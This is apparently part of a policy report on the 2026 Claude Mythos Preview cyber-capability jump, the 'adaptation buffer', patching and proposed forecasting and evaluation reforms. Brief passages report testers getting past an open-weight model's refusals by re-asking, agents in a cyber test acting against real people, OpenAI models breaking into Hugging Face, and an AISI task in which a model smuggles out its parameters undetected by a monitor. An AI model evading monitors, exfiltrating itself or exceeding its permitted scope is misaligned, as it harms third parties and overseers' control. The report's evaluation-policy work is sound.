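The public learned about the model by accident. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. In one of them, a draft announcement, Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. The company blamed the leak on human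 error and confirmed that it was testing the model with a few customers.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look overnight for ways to run code on someone else's machine, and they had a complete working exploit by morning.

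Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skills to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision. The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

Anthropic held back a general release and gave the model to defenders first. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. In October it moved these organisations into a larger programme, where security professionals can apply for three levels of access.

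Also on 7 April, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of the largest US banks to a meeting in Washington. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the danger and were protecting their systems. Three days later, the Bank of Canada met Canada's main banks for the same reason.

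By mid-April, Britain's AISI had tested Mythos Preview. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *AI cyber threats*, a letter to business leaders dated 15 April, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that AI's cyber abilities were now doubling every four months instead of every eight. They asked boards to discuss cyber security regularly, obtain the government's basic security certificate and rehearse their response to a serious attack.

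### What people had foreseen

The direction of progress was no surprise. Nolan reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex in February as its first model with "high" cyber capability, and that Opus 4.6, released the same week, could find previously unknown flaws in working software. Before the announcement, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had worked with AISI on advice about using AI for defence, which AISI published in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

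The leap in writing exploits was much harder to foresee. In March, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". When Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to attack flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability both to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and to combine those blocks into a complete one.

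Some of the jump may come from the task being all-or-nothing. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and grades the worst crash at each from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes of grades 1 and 2 as Opus 4.6, and ten at grade 5, where Opus 4.6 had caused none. A forecaster could have used minor crashes to track early progress, but earlier models had almost never got past grade 2, so their results gave little indication of when a model would reach grade 5.

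### Doubts about the size of the leap

Carlini and colleagues ran the Firefox test without the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The 181 exploits would therefore not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's machine.

Outsiders also could not check most of the findings, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published digital fingerprints of some of its reports. A fingerprint lets the company prove later that it already had a document in April, but does not show whether the document is correct.

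Australia's cyber agency says that researchers have reproduced many of the discoveries with cheap open-weight models, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. This weakens the idea that only the newest model could have found them, but a flaw is easier to find once someone has shown that it exists. Finding flaws was also not where Mythos Preview had improved most. Carlini and colleagues say that Opus 4.6 had already found serious ones almost everywhere they looked.

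AISI's tests are the best independent evidence. The average number of steps completed rose by 38 per cent, a clear but not enormous gain, yet the best result went from no complete attacks to three in ten attempts. AISI later ranked Mythos Preview and a competitor's model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever observed.

### What officials could do quickly

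| Event | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|
| US officials warn bank chiefs | Same day |
| British ministers publish their letter, citing AISI's tests | 8 days |
| NCSC tells organisations to prepare for a surge of software updates | 24 days |
| British financial authorities issue a joint statement | 38 days |
| President Trump signs the order on early access to new models | 56 days |
| The European Commission gains power to enforce its rules on the largest models | 117 days |

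In the first few weeks, officials could test the model, warn people and give advice without a new law. Creating obligations took much longer. In their joint statement of 15 May, the FCA (Britain's financial regulator), the Bank of England and the Treasury called for faster patching and quick recovery from attacks, but specified that they were introducing no new expectations. A bill to strengthen the protection of essential services was still going through Parliament when the ministers wrote their letter. The EU's duties already covered Mythos Preview, but Just Security points out that nobody could enforce them until August.

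The American bank meeting left no written record and produced no rules, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Two of the country's most senior financial officials warned five chief executives but gave no indication of what the law now expected of them. The article proposes that regulators decide in advance what would justify such a meeting and who must attend, including large energy and healthcare organisations. Attendees would receive a confidential written summary and take it to their boards. Regulators may prefer to leave no record, because a court could later demand it and it might limit their freedom to act. But the article argues that each company's lawyers will reconstruct the meeting anyway, and regulators will be unable to correct their versions.

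Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the company had agreed to hold it back "until our officials have figured everything out", but the leaked draft shows Anthropic was already planning a limited release. If a less cautious company had developed such a model first, officials would have had no procedure ready for responding.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that governments will find it harder to improvise responses to later surprises and may overreact. Hassett, for example, suggested requiring developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, as drug makers must with a new drug. Rules written within weeks of a surprise are likely to be less suited to the next one.

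### The adaptation buffer

A new ability usually appears first in a few expensive models that their developers keep private, and reaches everyone else later. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval the "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

The buffer ends because reaching any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3. To keep one dangerous ability scarce forever, a government would have to watch more and more people, eventually including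 owners of ordinary computers. Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion.

Toner's strategy doesn't need a forecast, because defenders can see what is coming from the best existing model. A good forecast still helps them start preparing before any model has the ability. Toner also supports modest delays in releasing models openly, which give defenders more time.

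For cyber abilities, the buffer can be estimated from how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI compared the best open-weight models with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

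If that lag held for Mythos Preview, the buffer would have ended between early August and early November 2026. AISI cautions that its results do not predict when open-weight models will match the jumps of April. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Six to seven months before October is March or April, around when Mythos Preview was announced, so the buffer for its skills may have lasted little more than half a year. The Australian agency says it is "no longer safe" to assume attackers will be many months behind.

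When an ability spreads, attackers also escape the restrictions that came with it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro is weaker at such attacks, but an attacker could run it about 71 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 attempt.

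### Whether defenders can patch in time

Finding a flaw is only the first step in removing it. Anthropic has professional reviewers check the most serious reports before it sends them to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers must then write and release a fix, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found.

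Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw within 135 days of reporting it, so the deadline for one reported on 7 April was 20 August. The table compares this date with the end of the buffer.

| Length of buffer | End of buffer | Time left to install fixes after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 August 2026 | None: it ends 13 days before the deadline |
| 7 months | 7 November 2026 | 79 days |
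| 10 months | 7 February 2027 | 171 days |

Many maintainers will finish well before the deadline, but Anthropic was still finding and checking flaws in April, so many reports went out after the 7th. With a four-month buffer, attackers could have a comparable model before some of the fixes exist.

Attackers can study a newly released fix to work out what was wrong, then exploit the flaw on systems that haven't installed it. Carlini and colleagues report that turning a published fix into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Mythos Preview did it unaided, and one difficult case took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. An organisation that installs updates once a month could be exposed for most of that month.

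The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) explains why installing updates is slow. A company needs a complete list of its devices and programs, enough trained staff to test each update, and a way of checking that none was missed. Without these, finding more flaws only adds to the backlog. A company that has 1,000 flaws and can fix 150 a month will still have 400 after four months. According to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, the NCSC similarly said that looking for flaws with AI helps only organisations that can deal with what they find.

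The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that on 1 May the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates. Computer Weekly quotes the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, who expects AI to force a correction of years of neglected security work. Organisations can prepare without knowing which model will come next. Cutting a month from patching times protects an organisation as much as adding a month to the buffer, and it also helps against every later model, whereas developers have to delay each new model separately.

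### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to look for other preparations of this kind. They take it as given that a dangerous ability exists and has spread, and ask what else has to happen before people suffer. Someone must use the ability, the use must succeed, and the success must lead to wider damage. Society can intervene before each of these. Their suggestions for cyberattacks on essential services include the following:

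| Intervention | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Fewer attempts | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers |
| Defend | Fewer successes | AI that finds and repairs flaws, networks for sharing information about attacks |
| Remedy | Less damage from each success | Backup power for hospitals, rehearsed plans for restarting a power grid, compensation |

The measures in each row reduce one factor in the estimate of harm: the number of people who try, the share of attempts that defences let through, or the damage per success. Halving all three cuts the expected loss to an eighth. In the invented example of invoice fraud, the loss would fall from $1.2 million a year to $150,000. If the model turned out to multiply fraudsters' success by 12 rather than 3, the loss would be $600,000 a year with the measures and $4.8 million without them. The measures remove the same proportion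 of the loss whether or not anybody foresaw the uplift, provided the model does not also help fraudsters get round them.

Some defences will need AI as good as the attackers'. In April, the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, asked AI companies to help build systems that find and deal with vulnerabilities on their own, according to Health Tech World's *AI companies urged to work with UK government on national cyber defence* (2026).

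Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out, measures whether it worked and then starts again. They define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. The cycle can be slow. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. For cyber security, society would have to complete the cycle within roughly half a year. Bengio and colleagues describe present efforts to build resilience against AI as "uneven and largely untested".

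### A channel for warnings

Defenders can use the time they have to prepare for a new capability only if they hear about it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a permanent system for telling them about dual-use capabilities, which people can use for both harm and defence. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts and on how security researchers already report software flaws. A developer, outside tester or anyone else who discovers such a capability would report it to a coordinator, preferably inside government. The coordinator would judge how serious it is and alert the agencies and companies that can act, before the public hears about it.

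The proposal addresses several weaknesses in the American system of 2024. Companies feared that officials would leak their trade secrets. Finders could get into legal trouble, for instance by showing that a model could work out classified nuclear information. No agency clearly had responsibility for newer dangers, such as models that deceive people. The paper recommends that Congress appoint the coordinator and that the president or Congress choose a lead agency for each type of threat beforehand.

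One of its hypothetical scenarios closely resembles what happened two years later. In it, a developer finds that an unreleased model is much better than earlier ones at attacking essential infrastructure, and tells the coordinator. The government's cyber security agency, CISA, confirms the result. Officials and the developer then use the model to find and fix flaws in several industries. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little.

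Parts of this scenario happened in 2026, when Anthropic spoke to CISA before the announcement and gave defenders the model. But the scenario gives defenders a year, about twice the lag that AISI measured. It also has a coordinator who decides which industries need to know, whereas in April the Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned the banks they dealt with. A hospital or a water company had to rely on public announcements unless it had its own contacts.

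British regulators partly filled that gap afterwards. In *Letter to operators of an essential service on cyber security implications*, Natalie Black wrote on behalf of Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, that it would contact the companies again to review their progress. Following up matters because a warning alone does not ensure that companies fix problems.

### Emergency plans and exercises

Some attacks will succeed even if everyone gets a warning. Toner suggests planning how the whole economy would respond to and recover from major AI-driven cyberattacks. Under the disclosure proposal, each developer would keep a plan for what to do if it discovers a dangerous ability in its own model. The plan would name the people who can restrict the model and the officials to call.

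Carlini and colleagues list questions that companies should answer before an emergency, such as what to do about a critical flaw in a program they still run but nobody supports, and how to cope with many incidents at once. Few security teams can hire enough people for a sudden surge, so they recommend letting AI sort alerts and keep records while people make the most important decisions.

An exercise shows whether a plan works. A bank could assume that its payment system is down and its latest backup is damaged, then time how long its staff take to restore service. The exercise is equally useful whether the imagined criminal has a new model or none at all, so the bank can run it without a view on AI progress. If restoring service takes four days and the bank can survive only two without it, the exercise has exposed a weakness that no test of a model would have revealed.

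### Putting resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) that resilience should be the overarching response to catastrophic risks from AI, and that reducing uncertainty should be a major goal of policy. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026), they accept that people will misuse AI but set a high bar for "extraordinary" measures. Such measures tend to restrict activity before any harm has occurred, limit the freedom of people not responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal process of government.

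Their main example of how much this takes is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which has required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Even partial enforcement was possible only because the weapons need enriched uranium. Toner's argument about falling costs suggests that AI has no equally lasting bottleneck. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that efforts to keep models away from attackers may take money and attention from repairing the weak systems that make attacks so damaging. Downes, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, describes the choice as one between a single big intervention and many little ones.

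When a government cannot predict what is coming, there is a strong case for small measures such as better backups and faster patching, because they are useful even if the feared model never appears. But Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start only because Anthropic kept the model from everyone else. Relying on resilience alone would have meant releasing the model to attackers and defenders at the same time, when almost none of the flaws had been fixed. Toner's combination of short delays and rapid repairs suits this case better than either indefinite restriction or no restriction.

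A government that drafts a resilience law only after a surprise will probably still be debating it when the buffer ends. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach therefore depends on governments paying for resilience before a surprise occurs, when other spending seems more urgent.

### Where attack outruns defence

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the end. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but they are now an essential part of defence. Carlini and colleagues concede, however, that attackers may have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly. Defenders' eventual advantage would not help a hospital that loses its records in the meantime.

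Defenders also have to protect every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a bank depends on software from ten suppliers, each with a 95 per cent chance of fixing its flaws in time. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The bank therefore has to limit what an intruder can reach as well as try to keep intruders out. Old equipment is harder still to protect, because there may be nobody left to write a fix.

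The buffer can also vanish at once if a thief copies a model's parameters or an insider leaks them. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company first offered it to researchers. Toner raises the possibility that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no private model to learn from and nothing to withdraw.

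Biology is a harder case than software because a company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine needs development, testing and manufacture. A few months' notice would not be enough. AISI measured the open-weight lag only for cyber abilities, and the lag in biology could be shorter or longer. Toner's suggestions include vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses, stocks of protective equipment, better detection of outbreaks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these take years to put in place, and Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun.

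Toner doubts that society could adapt well enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic and political turmoil. Toner is also much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience with criminals who get better tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

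## The research programme governments could fund

Governments can start improving defences without a forecast, but they need warnings to decide when to delay a release or start an expensive programme. Researchers have already proposed much of the work that would make these warnings earlier and more reliable.

### What became of the 2022 proposals

Ganguli and colleagues ended their 2022 paper with five proposals. Governments and companies have since worked most on testing and least on explaining sudden jumps in capability.

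| Proposal in 2022 | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Give academics the computing power to study large models | Limited: in 2025, researchers studying scale still relied on Pythia's small models |
| Learn to probe models for harmful behaviour ("red teaming") | Widespread among developers, government institutes and specialist companies |
| Try new forms of oversight, monitoring and auditing | Partial: the EU and California require reports, but the US federal government and Britain rely on consent |
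| Build better evaluation tools | Substantial, though mostly for running fixed tests |
| Study abrupt jumps in ability | Piecemeal: many separate studies, mostly of small models |

Companies have also adopted voluntary rules, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has released much of its testing software, with a guide that a single researcher or a new national institute can follow. But Ganguli's team particularly wanted tools that search for unknown abilities, which a fixed test cannot do.

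Some researchers have seen language models' capabilities jump on only a minority of tasks, though such jumps were not especially rare. They asked how often jumps happen, on what kinds of task, why, and whether anything gives advance warning. Nobody can yet answer these questions for frontier models.

### Forecasts on record before training

A developer could file a forecast with a public body before each large training run. The forecast would name the tests, scoring rules and token budgets, and give a range for each result. Afterwards, the public body would compare the ranges with the scores.

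To protect its secrets, a company could at first deposit only a digital fingerprint of its forecast. But it could deposit fingerprints of several contradictory forecasts and reveal only the most accurate one, so the registrar should count the deposits and require the company to reveal every forecast.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) illustrates another pitfall. On 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, the researchers registered forecasts of how the model would behave in ordinary use. After the release they improved their method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they looked at the results. On two statistical tests, the original forecasts had p-values of 0.64 and 0.13, so neither result was clearly better than chance. The revised forecasts had p-values of 0.20 and 0.006. The researchers did nothing improper, but the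 better forecasts came too late to inform a decision about release. A registry should score every version, and officials should judge a developer by the forecasts available when they had to make a decision.

Forecasts of abilities have passed a similar test on a small scale. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* fixed its rules in advance and predicted when a simple pattern-copying mechanism would appear in ten new training runs. All ten results fell within the predicted ranges, and there were no false alarms in 18 other runs set up so that the mechanism could not appear. Because the samples are small, ten successes out of ten are compatible with ranges that are right only 74 per cent of the time, and 18 runs without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent.

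A company's track record would also take time to build. A company whose 90 per cent ranges were right only 60 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of getting at least nine out of ten independent forecasts right. If its ranges were right 80 per cent of the time, that chance would be 38 per cent, so ten forecasts would expose gross overconfidence but could miss a milder case. Forecasts for a single model also tend to fail together, so the record has to cover several training runs. The scoring should penalise wide ranges, or companies will protect themselves by giving ranges that cover almost any result.

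The European Commission could start soonest, because developers that signed its code of practice already estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who oversaw the code worry that the Commission lacks the capacity to follow frontier trends, and they raise the idea of a technical foresight unit. This unit could run the registry.

Forecasts may also be useful during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. If that documentation included a forecast, a result far above the forecast range would be a reason to pause the run for testing.

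### Model families that outsiders can study

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast when frontier models would reach certain milestones. The attempt failed because the data were too poor. Few records linked a model's abilities to the resources used to train it, new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the old scale, and many results depended on the same few sources.

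A public laboratory could fill part of this gap by training a family of models that differ in one respect at a time, such as size, training text or random seed. It would save copies throughout training and give each model the same post-training. If every model used a tenth of the compute of the next larger one, all the smaller models together would add only about 11 per cent to the compute needed for the largest. Training a model with a hundredth of the largest one's compute 20 more times, to measure how much results vary by chance, would add about another 20 per cent.

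Universities and national computing centres could do this work. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues put the cost of training a model like GPT-3 at $1 million to $10 million, compared with $5 billion to build the Large Hadron Collider. Frontier models now cost far more, so a public family of models would lag behind them and might miss jumps in capability that occur only at larger scales. It would still help governments decide which early signs to include in their rules.

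### Testing while a model is still in training

Outsiders need access to versions that developers save during training if they are to study the largest models. Developers already share some of these. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Anthropic gave AISI an early version of a model on 22 September 2025. AISI used it to look for misaligned behaviour, such as attempts at self-preservation. A series of such versions would let researchers see how dangerous abilities develop.

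Earlier access would also give officials more time. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). Tests during that period, or during training, could have shown a government sooner that the model had become much better at writing exploits.

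AISI took up this problem on 12 October 2026 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. It warns that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems, especially because risks now emerge during development. Its priority is therefore to move safeguards and testing to an earlier stage. AISI sets out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent and proposes to develop them with companies, so that this work could later inform formal standards.

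AISI says it does not want to impose requirements on developers, and it has no power to make them hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its access to models before release has been under threat. An evaluator that depends on companies' cooperation has a reason to avoid offending them. Voluntary cooperation may produce workable practices faster than a law would, but the companies most likely to ignore those practices are the ones whose models governments most need to examine.

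Security is another obstacle, because a thief could misuse an unfinished model too. Outside researchers might have to work on the developer's computers or in a secure government building. If they showed how quickly abilities can change during training, officials would know how often to repeat their tests.

### Partial credit for dangerous tasks

A test of a complete attack may show nothing but failures until shortly before a model succeeds. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes a way to measure progress earlier. Staff take an ability that could let a model escape human control, break it into smaller ones, graph how those fit together, and build a test for each. They made 50 such tasks to track whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model must smuggle out a set of model parameters while doing a legitimate job, without another model detecting it.

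Evaluators must be careful about how they combine scores, because an average can hide a growing danger. Suppose an attack has three independent stages, at which a model succeeds 90, 80 and 2 per cent of the time. Its average score is 57 per cent, but it completes only 1.4 per cent of attacks. If a new model raises the success rate at the third stage to 50 per cent, the average rises by 16 points while complete attacks become 25 times as common. To notice this danger, officials need to track the weakest stage rather than the average. If an attacker can choose between two routes, officials also need to know which is easier.

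Government institutes and security agencies should probably do this work, because such a graph could show attackers how to get past the stage where they usually fail. The institutes and agencies should commit to a formula before testing the complete task, since it is easy to find one that fits afterwards. Experts may also overlook a route that a model later discovers. Biology will be the hardest field, because checking a formula there can require a laboratory trial.

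The results would help a government decide what should trigger new safeguards. They would also help it decide where to spend money on defence, by identifying the stage that still stops most attackers and would be worth strengthening.

### Secret tests that stay ahead of the models

A government could commission test tasks that no developer has seen, make some of them far too hard for current models, and replace part of the collection every few months. Running older models on the new tasks would keep the scores comparable. Officials could then judge from the results whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, with less worry that it had memorised the answers.

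NIST, the American standards agency, has begun to build something similar. It offers developers voluntary testing on unseen data in a closed environment, though the programme is still in its initial phase (NIST, 2026). The agency is also assigned to build and update evaluations related to national security, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

Hard tests are expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that EquiStamp, a testing company, received a request for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, with real, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each and compete with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10 to 20 per cent of the American testing centre's annual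 budget. The buyer would also have to choose between reporting a flaw, which spoils the test once the software's maker fixes it, and leaving the public exposed.

Secrecy keeps a test out of training data and away from criminals, but makes it harder to check. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's approach, summarised in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), is to be open about a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous data and techniques for bypassing safeguards.

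That leaves the tasks themselves unchecked, so a government could let a second team with security clearance inspect a random sample. If 5 per cent of a large collection were faulty, a sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty task. The government could also publish tasks when it retires them, except those that would help an attacker.

Realistic tests can cause harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Anyone who funds dangerous tests must also fund this kind of security.

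### Shared rules for reporting results

Two evaluators can get very different scores from the same model if one gives it better instructions or more tokens. In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance on running and reporting automated tests and invited comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, NAAIMES, an international network of ten members including Britain, the United States and the EU, completed its first shared guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

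The network's guidance recommends that evaluators record every prompt and setting they try, report the uncertainty in their results, and state whether a model's safeguards were on. It also recommends using separate questions for elicitation and for the final score, with 70 to 80 per cent for elicitation and 20 to 30 per cent for the score as a starting point. This prevents evaluators from tuning their prompts to the questions used for the score, but it makes the score less precise. On a 200-question test, a model scoring 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points if all the questions counted, and about 14 if only 50 did. Small tests therefore need more questions before evaluators can follow this advice and still get a reasonably precise score.

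Better statistics can recover some of that precision. CAISI applied a more elaborate statistical model to results from 22 language models and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The larger gap is that the network's guidance leaves out tests of agents, uplift trials and the interpretation of results, which matter most for estimating harm. The network plans to turn to agents next. Governments could speed this up by paying several teams to test the same model separately and comparing their scores. The spread would show how much a result depends on the evaluator, and officials could allow for that when deciding whether a model is safely below a threshold.

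*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators state whether they published a dated plan before they built their test, so that readers can tell a prediction from an explanation found afterwards. Adoption is voluntary, but a government could require this information whenever a company uses a test result to satisfy a law or win a contract.

### Assessors that companies do not pay

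The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) finds limits both in today's tests and in how the United States governs emerging risks. To improve governance, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors, so that the National Security Agency (NSA) does not judge models against its own standards unchecked.

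These are research organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. The Federation's candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a centre run by MITRE. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts. Because their agreements restrict outside work, they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do for cloud services that outside assessors have examined.

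The centres would be more independent of companies than of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose and pay the assessors checking the NSA's standards. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by having another agency appoint the assessors, or by requiring them to send their findings directly to Congress. The extra review would also have to fit into the 30 days the order gives the government with a new model.

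Independent staff also need to work inside the laboratories. In Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, a participant in an earlier evaluation effort regrets that the team lacked the money and access to work inside the leading ones. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing. Independent staff inside OpenAI might have made the link sooner.

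### Prediction or defence

Some arguments for putting resilience first imply that public money would do more good if spent on defence than on prediction. Even a correct forecast protects people only if someone acts on it, and forecasters have a record of underestimating AI, which makes this view more persuasive.

Governments cannot strengthen everything at once, and measurement helps them choose what to prioritise. AISI plans to share its evaluations and risk models on criminal misuse with other parts of government, partly to help decide where the police should concentrate their resources. It also plans to study which systems are most vulnerable to AI-assisted attacks. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, lists situational awareness alongside policy agility and incident response as the capacities a government needs (CNAS, 2025).

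Cutting research would also free little money. The American testing centre's entire budget is $10 million, a tenth of what Anthropic alone promised defenders in free use of Mythos Preview.

The value of a forecast depends on the decision it informs. In the earlier example of a $20 million defence programme, a model had a 20 per cent chance of being able to carry out a certain attack. Paying for the programme regardless gave an expected net gain of $20 million. Officials who knew at once whether the model was dangerous could save the money in the other 80 per cent of cases, raising the expected net gain to $36 million. A perfect answer would therefore be worth up to $16 million. If the same defences cost only $4 million, it would be worth at most $3.2 million. Cheap defences are worth buying without a forecast, and research is most valuable before expensive or irreversible decisions, such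 as whether to allow the release of an open-weight model.

The French national institute for AI evaluation recommends that evaluators with limited resources apply a similar test by first deciding whom the work will inform and which results would change what those people do next. By that standard, a registry and common reporting rules should come first, because they cost little and improve many decisions. Partial-credit tests of cyber and biological threats should be funded next, since they can guide both warnings and defences. A public model family would take longer to produce benefits, but companies have little commercial reason to publish one with all the data that forecasters need, so it would probably need public money.
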